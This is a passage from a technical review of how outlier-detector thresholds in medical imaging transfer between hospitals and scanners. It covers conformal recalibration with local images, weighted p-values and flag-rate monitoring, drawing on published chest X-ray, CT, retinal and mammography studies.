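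They present the rule as an alternative to Youden's index that accounts for how common a disease is, but the two rules are identical if the TPR and the alert rate come from the same patients. The alert rate is p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR. If raising TPR by one point raises the alert rate by one point, it must also raise FPR by one point, which is the condition for the maximum of TPR − FPR. The implied cost ratio is again (1 − p)/p. For outpatients, that is about 3 for fluid around the lung and 39 for a collapsed lung, which 2.5% of them had.

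In the study, the rules could give different thresholds because the detection rates came from the selected X-rays and the alert rates from routine ones. Combining rates from two sets of images can also be misleading. For suspected pneumonia in outpatients, the adjusted threshold raised the detection rate by 45 percentage points but the alert rate by 52, so the change as a whole missed the study's own target. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the two sets may bias the predicted detection rates.

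The approach is still practical for an outlier detector because the routine images need no labels. A team can estimate the catch rate from a small collection of known outliers and count flags on all the images that pass through the department. It should replace the one-for-one exchange with a rate based on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is R times as bad and a fraction p of images are outliers, the team should lower the threshold until catching one more percentage point of outliers adds p(1 + R) percentage points of flags. With 1% outliers and a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the team should stop at 0.21 points. A one-for-one exchange would treat a miss as 99 times as bad, and the detector in the example would then flag about 1,260 of the 10,000 X-rays to catch 71 outliers.

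## Whether a threshold set at one hospital holds at another

Every rule so far relies on new images resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Images from a new hospital may not resemble them, even if none are outliers. The hospital's scanner may produce noisier images, its archive may compress them, or its patients may be older, and any of these can change the scores of ordinary X-rays.

In the running example, ordinary X-rays have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. If a new scanner raises every score by δ standard deviations, the false-alarm rate becomes

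1 − Φ(1.645 − δ).

The table assumes that scores for the unseen disease, with a mean of 1 on the old scanner, move by the same amount.

| Change in every score | False-alarm rate | False alarms per 400 ordinary X-rays | Unseen disease missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 2 | 95% |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 6 | 87% |
| None | 5% | 20 | 74% |
| +0.5 | 13% | 50 | 56% |
| +1 | 26% | 104 | 36% |
| +2 | 64% | 255 | 9% |

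An upward shift is easy to notice because staff suddenly have far more images to check, but they can easily overlook a downward one. A department that sees two false alarms a day instead of 20 may be pleased, although the detector now misses 95% of the unseen disease.

When the detector's scores shift at a new hospital, the false-alarm rate rises by a larger factor if the threshold is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies a 5% false-alarm rate by about five and a 1% rate by nine. Collecting more calibration images at the old hospital doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the old hospital's rate more precise.

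The change can also affect only part of a hospital. If a department replaces one of four equally busy scanners and scores on the new one rise by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate is 26% on the new scanner but about 10% across all four.

### Threshold drift and ranking loss

The table shows threshold drift alone. All scores shift by δ, so AUROC stays at 0.76 and adding δ to the threshold restores the original error rates. A new hospital can also cause ranking loss, where ordinary images and outliers become harder to tell apart, and changing the threshold cannot fix this.

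The false-alarm rate alone doesn't distinguish a shift in scores from a loss of separation between ordinary images and outliers. Suppose one new scanner adds 0.5 to every score. Another leaves the average scores unchanged but adds noise that raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5 for both ordinary images and outliers. At the old threshold, the false-alarm rate is 13% on the first scanner and 14% on the second. If the department resets the threshold to give 5% on each, the miss rate for the unseen disease returns to 74% on the first scanner but rises to 84% on the second, where AUROC has fallen to 0.68.

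A team can use ordinary images from the new hospital to check whether the threshold still flags the intended share of them, but it needs outliers from that hospital to check whether the detector still ranks outliers as more unusual than ordinary images.

### From NIH X-rays to Indiana

To test whether a threshold transfers, researchers can fix it at one site and count how many ordinary images the detector flags at another. When the thresholds of the two retinal models described earlier were left unchanged, the share of ordinary images flagged rose from 10% to 23% in a public collection for UIOS, and from 10% to at least 48% across five collections for FMUE.

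Shahriyar and colleagues ran the same kind of test on chest X-rays. Their detector looks for generated images rather than outliers in general, but its false alarms on genuine X-rays show what can happen to a conformal threshold. They set the threshold for 5% false alarms on NIH images, then applied it unchanged to 957 genuine X-rays from Open-I, a collection from Indiana University.

They compared several versions of the detector. The main one used features from DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, and another used features from the image encoder of MedGemma, a medical model. In both, a linear classifier turned the features into a score. A third was the version based on six pixel statistics.

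| What the detector uses | Genuine NIH X-rays flagged | Genuine Open-I X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 features | 4.8% (110 of 2,297) | 59.4% (568 of 957) |
| MedGemma features | 4.7% (107 of 2,297) | 15.9% (152 of 957) |
| Six pixel statistics | 2.2% (50 of 2,297) | 2.8% (27 of 957) |

If the scores were normally distributed, as in the running example, 59.4% would correspond to an upward shift of about 1.9 standard deviations, and 15.9% to a shift of about 0.65. The first two detectors behaved almost identically on NIH images, so a buyer could not have predicted from their false-alarm rates there which one would do worse in Indiana.

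The pixel statistics gave the most stable false-alarm rate, but they caught only 56% of the generated images in the main test, compared with about 93% for each of the other two.

The cause of the extra flags is uncertain. Shahriyar and colleagues converted all images to greyscale and to the same size, so differences in colour or size can't explain them. They trained the linear classifiers to separate NIH X-rays from the output of one generator, and they warn that such classifiers may react to how an image was acquired or compressed. A genuine X-ray could then score as generated because it looks unlike NIH images. A detector that measures unfamiliarity directly might react more or less strongly, so the rates from a hospital's own detector may differ from 59% and 16%.

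The Open-I test can't show whether the problem is only threshold drift, because it measured only false alarms. The main detector flagged 59.4% of the genuine Open-I images and 93.5% of the generated ones. These two rates are compatible with any AUROC from 0.38 to 0.96.

### What compression does to the threshold

Shahriyar and colleagues did separate drift from ranking loss in another experiment. They altered the NIH images and the generated images in 12 ways, including JPEG compression and shrinking, and kept the main detector unchanged. For each alteration, they applied the old threshold, then one recalibrated on NIH images altered the same way.

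The table shows two of the alterations. The second shrinks images from 256 to 128 pixels and enlarges them again, which removes fine detail. The first row uses the full test sets, and the others use 1,000 images of each kind.

| Images | AUROC | Old threshold: false alarms | Old threshold: generated images caught | New threshold: false alarms | New threshold: generated images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
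| Unaltered | 0.985 | 4.8% | 93.5% | – | – |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.841 | 82.0% | 98.7% | 6.5% | 48.6% |
| Shrunk to 128 pixels | 0.828 | 80.7% | 97.8% | 11.7% | 59.5% |

With the old threshold, the detector caught more generated images after compression than before, but only because it flagged nearly everything, including 82% of the genuine X-rays. Recalibration cut the false-alarm rate to 6.5%, but the detector then caught just under half of the generated images. Drift caused most of the false alarms at the old threshold, and ranking loss caused the lower catch rate after recalibration.

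Recalibration reduced the false alarm rate by 34 percentage points and the detection rate by 19, averaged over the unaltered images and all 12 alterations. Training the linear classifier on both unaltered and altered images recovered about 15 points of detection, with slightly fewer false alarms. A detector that has become worse at ranking images can therefore sometimes be repaired, but only by changing the detector itself.

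Recalibration also missed its 5% target, even though all the genuine images came from one collection. For shrunken images, the false-alarm rate was 11.7%, with a standard error of only about 0.8 points given 3,000 calibration and 1,000 test images. The calibration and test images came from different parts of the collection, which contain different mixes of views. Front-to-back views, often taken at the bedside, make up 24% of the test images but only 18% of the development images, which came from the same pool as the calibration images.

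If every false alarm came from front-to-back views, this difference would raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 6.6%. That could explain the result after JPEG compression but not the 11.7%. Some other difference between the two parts of the collection must matter once fine detail is gone. A team that recalibrates on altered copies of old images should still check the new threshold on images from the hospital where it will use the detector.

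### Disease classifiers at three sites

Disease classifiers also use thresholds, and more studies compare them across hospitals than compare out-of-distribution detectors. These studies provide indirect evidence, because a classifier's score measures signs of a disease rather than how unfamiliar an image is.

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays, the convolutional network DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For each disease, it chose the threshold with the best F1 score on NIH validation images, then applied that threshold unchanged to 720 X-rays from Stanford Hospital (CheXpert) and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR).

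The networks still ranked patients well. On the eight findings that NIH and CheXpert share, DenseNet-121 had an average AUROC of 0.857 at NIH and 0.824 at Stanford. On the ten findings the researchers could evaluate in Hanoi, its AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.829 at NIH. The share of disease detected at the old thresholds changed much more than the AUROC did.

| Finding | Network | New site | Caught at NIH | Caught at the new site |
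|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 42.4% | 0.8% |
| Enlarged heart | DenseNet-121 | Stanford | 40.9% | 13.6% |
| Partly collapsed lung | ViT-B/16 | Stanford | 49.5% | 70.0% |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | ViT-B/16 | Hanoi | 20.2% | 44.7% |

DenseNet-121 detected edema in one of the 121 Stanford patients who had it, although its AUROC for edema there was 0.83. ViT-B/16 detected it in none of them, with an AUROC of 0.76. If the scores of patients with edema were normally distributed, DenseNet-121's drop in sensitivity would correspond to a downward shift in those scores of about 2.2 standard deviations.

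The changes went in both directions, even for one network at one hospital, so adding a single correction to every threshold wouldn't fix them. Tracking the total number of flags would have done little to reveal them. DenseNet-121 called 7.6% of all image-finding pairs positive at NIH and 8.3% at Stanford, even though disease was about two and a half times as common in the Stanford set.

The higher frequency of disease can't by itself explain the missed edema, because a fixed threshold catches the same share of patients with a disease however common the disease is, provided their scores stay the same. Differences between the patients, the images and the reference diagnoses might explain it. Most of the Stanford X-rays with a recorded view were front-to-back, while most NIH X-rays were back-to-front. Software extracted the NIH diagnoses from radiology reports, while a panel of radiologists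 made the Stanford diagnoses and may have recognised milder cases.

Chapagai and colleagues also found a score that related to errors differently at different hospitals. They tried to detect wrong diagnoses by combining a network's confidence with a measure of how closely its heatmap (a map of the image areas behind a diagnosis) concentrated on the chest. Among DenseNet-121 diagnoses with the same confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were wrong slightly more often at NIH but less often in Hanoi. When the researchers applied the NIH combination in Hanoi, the heatmap measure lowered the AUROC for finding wrong positive diagnoses by 0.023. A new threshold can't fix this, because the measure moves images the wrong way in the ranking and changing the threshold doesn't reorder them.

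### When the ranking fails too

Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, found a much larger drop in ranking performance. They trained seven kinds of network on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested every network on all four, keeping its original thresholds. In most tests on a new collection, the networks caught a very large share of disease but also called most healthy patients diseased, the opposite of what happened with edema at Stanford.

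A ResNet50 network trained on CheXpert is typical. It correctly classified 79% of the CheXpert images without a given finding, but only 32% of such images in MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.828 to 0.563, so threshold drift was only part of the problem, and the network would have classified the Boston images poorly even at the best threshold.

The two studies' results differ most for networks trained on NIH and tested on CheXpert. In Rafferty and Rajan's test, the AUROC of all seven networks fell from 0.87–0.92 to 0.48–0.54, which is close to chance. Chapagai and colleagues saw only a small loss with the same two sources. Their CheXpert images had diagnoses from panels of radiologists, while Rafferty and Rajan used automatically extracted labels and a different set of findings. Wrong labels can lower AUROC, but they are unlikely to explain a fall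 to chance on their own, because the same networks reached 0.74–0.85 on such labels when trained on CheXpert. Differences in training or image preparation may also have contributed.

The two results show that a hospital can't assume the ranking will hold, even between two large American collections that many researchers use. Neither result alone shows how much worse a hospital should expect the ranking to get.

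### A CT guarantee after transfer

The same problem affects statistical guarantees for software that outlines organs. *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation* (Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer, 2026) used a network that gives each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) a probability of belonging to an organ. A voxel counts as part of the organ if its probability reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold misses less of the organ but includes more surrounding tissue.

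The researchers set a separate threshold for each of 12 organs, using 236 scans from AMOS, the collection they had also used to train the network. With each threshold, they aimed to keep the average share of missed organ voxels at or below 10%, with 90% confidence. Like a conformal false-alarm rate, this guarantee requires the calibration scans and new scans to be exchangeable. When they repeatedly split the AMOS scans into calibration and test groups, every organ stayed within the 10% limit in at least 95% of the splits.

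They then applied the thresholds unchanged to 163 scans from RAOS, a clinical collection that includes cancer patients and people who have had organs partly or wholly removed. The average share of missed voxels exceeded the 10% limit for seven of the 12 organs. It rose from 6.3% to 29.7% for the duodenum and from 6.4% to 14.3% for the right kidney. The liver, stomach and bladder stayed below 10%. Both adrenal glands did too, but only because their thresholds were zero, which marks every voxel in the scan as part of the gland.

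Surgery doesn't seem to be the main cause. The average share of missed voxels was 11.1% in patients without organ removal, 11.1% after partial removal and 12.2% after full removal. The collection lacks the scanner details that would help identify another cause.

The thresholds seemed to transfer better when they were calibrated on fewer scans. When Adhikary and colleagues used only 59 AMOS scans, two organs typically exceeded the limit instead of seven. A smaller sample leaves more uncertainty, so to keep its guarantee the method set lower thresholds, which marked more tissue. With a 5% limit, the number of organs exceeding it fell from six to zero, but eight of the 12 thresholds marked every voxel.

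A cautious threshold can hide drift in an outlier detector too. In the running example, the stricter conformal rule with 99 calibration images gives a threshold of about 2.05. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.5, this threshold gives 6% false alarms, compared with 13% for the ordinary threshold. A team might conclude that its detector transfers well, when the extra margin has merely absorbed the shift. That margin also makes the detector miss 71% of the unseen disease instead of 56%.

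### Scanner settings within one collection

The studies above compare collections that differ in many ways. In *CURE-OOD*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated individual scanner settings more closely. They used CT scans of 2,366 patients with head and neck cancer and trained networks to predict how long each patient would live or remain free of recurrence. For each setting, they trained on the more common group of scans and tested on 100 scans from that group and 100 from the other. For slice thickness, for example, they trained on 2 mm slices and counted 2.5 mm slices as outliers.

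The table shows the results for overall survival. The C-index is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the network gives a higher risk to the one who dies sooner, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HazardDev, a score the researchers designed for survival predictions, adds up how far a patient's predicted risk over time lies above the training average.

| Setting that changed | C-index, usual setting | C-index, changed setting | AUROC of energy | AUROC of HazardDev |
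|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel spacing | 0.716 | 0.668 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Exposure time | 0.725 | 0.686 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Slice thickness | 0.658 | 0.657 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| X-ray tube current | 0.743 | 0.682 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Energy had an AUROC below 0.5 in every row, so scans with a changed setting tended to score as more ordinary than scans with the usual setting. Zhao and colleagues explain that energy and similar scores assume a network's outputs measure confidence in a class, but a survival network's outputs describe risk over time. The reversal may therefore not occur in a disease classifier.

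CURE-OOD doesn't test a threshold, but we can use the running example to estimate false-alarm rates from its AUROCs. Energy's average AUROC of 0.41 corresponds to a downward shift in scores of about 0.3 standard deviations, which would lower a 5% false-alarm rate to 2.5%. HazardDev's average of 0.59 corresponds to an upward shift of similar size, which would raise the rate from 5% to about 9%. Both shifts are small compared with the one on Open-I.

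HazardDev also gives a high score to any patient with a high predicted risk, even on a familiar scanner. With the same threshold, a hospital that treats sicker patients would therefore get more flags, even if it made its scans the same way.

### Is a scan from a new hospital an outlier?

The 568 flagged Open-I X-rays are genuine, so they are false alarms for a detector of generated images. Whether they would be false alarms for a general outlier detector depends on how an outlier is defined. OpenOOD counts images from an unfamiliar scanner as ordinary, while Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to flag them. Studies of retinal photographs disagree in the same way.

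In *Adaptive Gating and Focal Debiasing for robust few-shot retinal disease classification*, Muchuchuti and Viriri (2026) trained a classifier on ODIR-5K, a Chinese collection, and chose the detector's threshold on ODIR-5K validation images with Youden's index. They treated Messidor-2, DDR and part of EyePACS as outliers, arguing that these are realistic outliers because the patients, cameras and procedures differ. Flagging any photograph from these collections therefore counts as a success, even if the classifier would have diagnosed it correctly.

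In *Application of an Anomaly Detection Model to Screen for Ocular Diseases*, Han, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on photographs of healthy eyes, many of them from EyePACS, and tested it on two outside datasets, ODIR-5K and Messidor-2. They counted healthy eyes as normal wherever the photographs came from, and any eye disease as abnormal. If a detector flagged all 1,017 photographs of healthy eyes in Messidor-2, every flag would be correct by the first study's definition but a false alarm by this one.

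Han and colleagues report that their detector correctly passed 82.6% of healthy eyes in the internal test and 85.2% in an outside collection from Beijing. The Beijing figure should probably be 83.3%, because the paper appears to have swapped the shares of healthy and diseased eyes classified correctly. Healthy eyes made up 94% of that collection, and the reported overall accuracy of 83.35% is possible only if the two shares are switched back. With either figure, the false-alarm rate was similar in both tests.

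This is encouraging, but it doesn't cleanly test whether a fixed threshold holds at a new site. Han and colleagues chose the threshold with Youden's index and don't make clear whether they kept it for the outside collection. They also had ophthalmologists remove poor-quality photographs, which took out some of the images most likely to cause false alarms at a new site.

To decide what to do with a flag, a hospital needs to know whether the classifier still works on the flagged images, which neither definition specifies. If it does, the images are ordinary for practical purposes, and the extra flags only waste staff time. If it doesn't, resetting the threshold to 5% would remove justified warnings and let the classifier's errors through.

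The detector's score alone can't show whether a threshold holds at another hospital, because images can look different without being harder to diagnose. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to recognise which of their four collections an X-ray came from, and it was almost always right. A detector equally sensitive to the source would flag nearly every image from a new hospital, even if the classifier still worked there. Chapagai and colleagues' classifiers ranked patients at least as well in Hanoi as at NIH, so flagging every Hanoi X-ray would have done little good.

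Across 16 combinations of scanner setting and predicted outcome, Zhao and colleagues compared how well HazardDev recognised the changed scans with how much the C-index fell. The correlation was only 0.26, but with 16 points the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the result doesn't rule out a useful connection. Some of the measured falls in the C-index are also very uncertain, because only 134 of the 2,366 patients had a regional recurrence, or about six in a test set of 100.

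Judging images by whether the classifier works on them can give different answers for different diseases. The same Stanford X-ray may be ordinary for a classifier looking for a partly collapsed lung and an outlier for one looking for edema. The answer can also change when the hospital adjusts the classifier. DenseNet-121 ranked Stanford patients well by how likely they were to have edema, but at its old threshold it missed almost all of those who had it. With a new threshold for edema, it might work well enough for those X-rays to count as ordinary.

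This definition also requires local images with known diagnoses, whereas measuring a detector's flag rate does not. If a newly installed detector flags 60% of a hospital's images, the hospital knows that its images differ from the calibration images. But it won't know whether to raise the detector's threshold or stop using the classifier until it compares the classifier's answers with correct diagnoses.

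## Resetting the threshold with local images and checking it in use

A newly installed detector may flag far more than its intended 5% of images even though the classifier still reads the flagged images correctly. The hospital can then recalibrate the detector, which means setting a new threshold from ordinary local images without retraining. Someone has to recognise the outliers among the local images.

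### From local images to a new threshold

1. Collect consecutive images. A department that takes 200 chest X-rays a day can gather 1,400, one per patient, in a little over a week. Taking them in order keeps night shifts, bedside X-rays and older machines in their real proportions.
2. Set aside the last 400 for testing. A split by date is a more realistic test than a random one, because the threshold will only ever be used on later images.
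3. Have someone look at the highest-scoring of the first 1,000 images and remove the real outliers. Unusual but ordinary images stay in.
4. Recompute the threshold. With 1,000 ordinary images and a 5% target, the conformal rule puts it at the 50th-highest score.
5. Apply it to the 400 test images and check by eye which flags are false alarms. About 20 are expected. Given the sizes of both sets, anything from 10 to 30 is compatible with a 5% rate.
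6. Record the threshold, the dates of the images, the versions of the detector and classifier, and each scanner's model, software and compression settings. Without this record, nobody can tell later whether the threshold still belongs to the system in use.

One week of images can still be unrepresentative. Images from July will include few winter chest infections, so a department that sets its threshold then should repeat the test in another season.

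### What a new threshold can repair

In the running example, a new scanner raises the scores of ordinary X-rays by 1. The old threshold of 1.645 then gives a false alarm rate of 26%. Recalibration raises the threshold to 2.645, which brings the rate back to 5%. How this affects detection of the unseen disease depends on how much the new scanner raises the scores of X-rays showing it.

| Rise in the unseen disease's scores | AUROC | Missed at 1.645 | Missed at 2.645 |
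|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 36% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 56% | 87% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 74% | 95% |

In the first row, recalibration restores the detector's earlier performance. In the last row, the detector flags 5% of ordinary X-rays and 5% of X-rays with the disease, so it is no better than flagging images at random. A test on ordinary images gives 5% false alarms in all three rows, so only local X-rays of diseases the classifier wasn't trained on can show which row applies. Fifty such X-rays would usually be enough to tell the first row from the last, since the detector would flag about 13 in the first row and two or three in the last.

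*CalibCause* (2026), a study of software that grades diabetic retinopathy, measured how much performance new thresholds can recover at an unfamiliar site. It used quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement between ordered grades and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On EyePACS photographs, a model trained without that collection scored 0.524, and one trained on it scored 0.746. Refitting the four cutoffs between grades on 200 labelled EyePACS photographs raised the first model's score by about 0.07 to 0.09, leaving a gap of about 0.15 to 0.2. The same refit gained only 0.011 for the model already trained on EyePACS, so most of the first model's gain came from correcting a difference between sites.

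The remaining gap could come from the smaller training set or from photographs that look different, and the experiment didn't separate the two. Refitting also changed which of three models was best. A hospital comparing several detectors should therefore reset each one's threshold on local images first.

### Outliers among the local images

Outliers hidden among the local images raise the threshold, as in the earlier example with 400 calibration images. If 20 high-scoring knee X-rays remain among the 1,000 images, the threshold on the new scanner is about 2.87 instead of 2.645. The actual false-alarm rate is then 3.1% instead of 5%. If the unseen disease's scores have also risen by 1, the detector misses 81% of its cases instead of 74%.

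The flag rate wouldn't reveal the mistake. If new images contain the same share of knee X-rays, the detector flags about 30 ordinary images and 20 outliers per 1,000, which is the 5% the hospital expected.

Checking the highest-scoring images by eye solves the problem. Bashari and colleagues prove that this approximately preserves the false-alarm rate for up to α(n + 1) checks, where α is the target rate and n is the number of images. For 1,000 images and a 5% target, the limit is 50 checks. In the example, all 20 knee X-rays are among the 50 images checked. Removing them leaves 980 scores, the 49th-highest of which becomes the threshold, and the average false-alarm rate returns to 5.0%.

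They tested this on everyday photographs with a 1% target. When 3% of the calibration images were hidden outliers, checking 50 images increased the number of outliers detected by 52%, almost as much as the 55% from removing every hidden outlier. With 5% hidden outliers, checking 50 images increased detections by 79%, compared with 96% from removing them all. Checking 50 random images and calibrating only on the ordinary ones among them couldn't flag any outliers at this target, because so few images can't produce a p-value of 1% or less.

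A random check is also a poor way to clean the set. A reviewer who looks at 100 of the 1,000 images at random will find two of the 20 knee X-rays on average, and none about 12% of the time. But a random check can find outliers with ordinary scores, which a check of the top 50 misses. These barely affect the threshold, but the hospital can use them to estimate the miss rate. They take longer to find than knee X-rays, because the reviewer has to read each image properly to recognise a disease outside the classifier's training.

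### A threshold reset in Newfoundland

A breast-screening study also chose its threshold on one part of the local data and tested it on the rest. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, trained a network on 11,913 screening examinations from the United States and Australia, then applied it with fixed weights to 5,997 examinations from Newfoundland and Labrador. The threshold is used to dismiss examinations with low cancer scores as normal, so that no radiologist has to read them, rather than to flag outliers. An unusual image with a low cancer score could therefore be dismissed too.

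The researchers chose the threshold on 20% of the Newfoundland cases and applied it once to the other 80%, about 4,797 examinations with 119 cancers. The network dismissed 12.95% of examinations when the target was to keep 98% of cancers for review, and 19.87% when the target was 95%. The reported confidence bounds correspond to one cancer among about 621 dismissed examinations at the 98% target and five among about 953 at the 95% target.

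The part of the data used to choose the threshold contained only 30 cancers. Keeping at least 98% of them means keeping all 30, and keeping at least 95% means losing at most one. The two thresholds therefore differ by a single cancer in the selection data, but the share of examinations dismissed differs by seven percentage points. Shafie and colleagues acknowledge that individual cancers can have a large effect on the threshold.

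In the separate test, a comparison network with standard training missed the 98% target on the remaining 80% of cases, although it had met the target on the cases used to choose its threshold. Testing only on the cases used to choose the threshold would not have revealed this failure.

The study doesn't show how much the reset itself helped, because Shafie and colleagues never tried the original threshold on the Newfoundland cases. The network ranked those cases practically as well as a version trained on Newfoundland data, with an AUROC of 0.721 compared with 0.722. Resetting a threshold can work when the ranking carries over to the new site in this way.

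The threshold is easier to set for an outlier detector calibrated on ordinary images, because almost every local image can be used. But if the hospital wants the threshold to catch a given share of local outliers and has only 30 of them, it has too few images.

A single random split can also give an unusually good or bad result. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) therefore resets its thresholds on 10% of a new dataset, tests them on the other 90%, and repeats this with 200 random splits. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) also uses 200 random draws to recalibrate on tissue slides from a hospital. Repetition shows how much the result depends on which images are in the calibration set. But all the splits reuse the same images, so they can't show how much the result would vary between hospitals.

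### Reusing the old calibration set with weights

A hospital with too few checked images of its own can sometimes reuse the old hospital's calibration set, giving more weight to the images that resemble its own. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe this as a remedy for covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but the meaning of "ordinary" stays the same. The weight w(x) is how common images like x are at the new hospital divided by how common they are at the old one. *ConfHit* (2026) writes out the resulting p-value for the opposite score direction. With higher scores meaning more unusual, it is

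p = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) for calibration images scoring at least as high as x] / [w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ)].

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose an old calibration set has 800 X-rays of standing patients and 200 taken at the bedside, while half of the X-rays at a new hospital are taken at the bedside. Each standing X-ray gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each bedside X-ray gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If bedside X-rays score 1 higher on average, a threshold of 2.0 gives 5% false alarms on the old set but 9% at the new hospital. Weighting raises the threshold to about 2.34 and restores the 5% rate.

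Weighting can change whether the detector flags an image. Suppose 10 standing and 20 bedside calibration X-rays score at least as high as a new bedside X-ray. The detector flags the new X-ray using its ordinary p-value of 31/1,001, or 3.1%, but passes it using its weighted p-value of 58.75/1,002.5, or 5.9%.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. In this example, the 1,000 weighted images give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones, and that number would fall to about 250 if 90% of the new hospital's X-rays were taken at the bedside. Weighting can't help if the old set has no images like the new ones, which is a serious limit for a new scanner. Rafferty and Rajan's network could almost always identify which collection a chest X-ray came from, which suggests that images from different hospitals may overlap very little. Weights based only on known facts, such as the view,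 avoid this problem but don't correct for differences between scanners.

The weights are usually unknown too, so the hospital has to estimate them, for example with a model that learns to tell old images from new ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that the false-alarm guarantee then depends on how accurate the estimates are. Outliers can distort them. If mistagged knee X-rays occur only among the new images, the model may give knees large weights, as if they were typical of the new hospital.

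A large weight can make an image impossible to flag, because the image's own weight appears in the numerator of its p-value. If the calibration weights add up to 1,000 and a knee X-ray has a weight of 60, its p-value is at least 60/1,060, or 5.7%, however high it scores. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) compares this p-value with a randomised version, which multiplies the image's own weight in the numerator by a random number between 0 and 1. This removes the lower limit, but the detector might then flag a file on one run and pass it on the next, which would be hard to justify in a clinic.

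Weighting also undermines the usual proof for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure when images are tested in batches. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) offers a replacement procedure that controls the share of false alarms among flagged images. A hospital that can check several hundred local images will usually find it simpler to calibrate on them directly.

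### Watching the flag rate

Once the new threshold is in use, the department can count flags each day. With 200 images a day and a 5% flag rate, it should expect 10 flags a day with a standard deviation of about 3. If images are independent, 17 or more flags will occur by chance on about one day in 42, and 20 or more on about one day in 375. If the department investigates whenever it sees 20 or more flags in a day, it should expect about one unnecessary investigation a year.

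| What changes | Expected flags a day |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| A software update raises all scores by 0.5 | 25 |
| One of four scanners scores 1 higher | 20 |
| Ten mistagged knee X-rays arrive | 20 |
| A software update lowers all scores by 0.5 | 3 |

The scanner and the knee X-rays produce the same number of flags but need different responses, so someone has to look at a sample of the flagged images. If half of them show knees, the department should correct the tags and leave the threshold alone. If they are ordinary chest X-rays from one machine, it should check that the classifier still works on them and then recalibrate for that machine. Counting flags separately for each scanner makes a problem with one machine easier to find, because the affected scanner would produce about 13 flags from its 50 daily images instead of two or three.

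A fall in the flag rate is harder to notice in daily counts, because a day with only three flags can occur by chance even when the rate has not changed. Over a week of 1,400 images, the department would expect 70 flags with a standard deviation of about 8, so a total of 22 would clearly show a fall.

A steady flag rate doesn't show how many cases the detector misses. Suppose one patient a day has the unseen disease, and the detector's miss rate for it rises from 74% to 95%. The department loses about one flag every five days, too few to notice. To find misses, someone has to examine images the detector passed. If radiologists read every image anyway, the department can search their reports for diseases outside the classifier's training. Otherwise someone has to read a random sample of the passed images, and reading 1,000 would turn up only four or five cases.

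After a software update, the department can run a file of known outliers through the old and new versions and compare the results. It can't use the file to test a new scanner, because the stored images came from the old one.

Resetting the threshold automatically every week would defeat this kind of monitoring. If the software always flags the highest-scoring 5% of the latest images, the flag rate stays near 5% even when the images change. If an unfamiliar disease became more common, its high scores would push the threshold up and more of its cases would go unflagged.

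### Using every p-value to detect a change

Daily counts record only whether an image crossed the threshold. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a method that uses each image's p-value, called a conformal martingale. The software starts with a balance of 1 and, for each new image with p-value p, multiplies it by

ε · p^(ε − 1),

where ε is a setting between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the balance by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the balance ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. In the running example, if all scores rise by 1 just as monitoring begins, the balance typically reaches 100 after about a dozen images.

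The basic version reacts slowly to later changes, because the balance usually shrinks while images are ordinary. After 1,000 ordinary images, the same rise would take more than 450 further images to detect. A version that keeps restarting reacts faster. The basic formula also responds only to small p-values, so it would never raise an alarm about falling scores, which increase misses.

The 1% limit holds only if each p-value is valid given the earlier ones. A fixed calibration set, which most hospitals would use, doesn't guarantee this. Hennhöfer and colleagues also used a fixed set in some runs, and they call those runs illustrative. In their demonstration on a standard set of non-medical measurements, the share of anomalies grew over time. A new scanner could trigger the same alarm, so someone still has to look at the images to find the cause.

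### Changes that call for a new check

Few published studies measure how an outlier detector's flag rate changes after a scanner or software upgrade. The *Survey of image processing settings used for mammography systems* (2025), which covers the United Kingdom, argues that AI software will need setting up for each screening unit because processing settings change how images look. It also calls for units to manage later equipment changes so that the software keeps working, but it doesn't measure how such changes affect the software. In the compression experiment by Shahriyar and colleagues, false alarms rose from 4.8% to 82%, so even a new archive setting can justify a check.

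The threshold should also be checked after a change to the model. *Robust by Design* (2026), which describes monitoring for a model that reads kidney tissue images, reports the model's uncertainty threshold after each retraining with a new image. The changes were negligible, but adding one image is a much smaller change than replacing the model. The framework also sets its distance thresholds at the 80th percentile of the original data. A detector with that threshold would flag about 40 of 200 ordinary images a day, so a department that adopts such a system should check the percentile before looking for drift.

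### Rules on changing the threshold after approval

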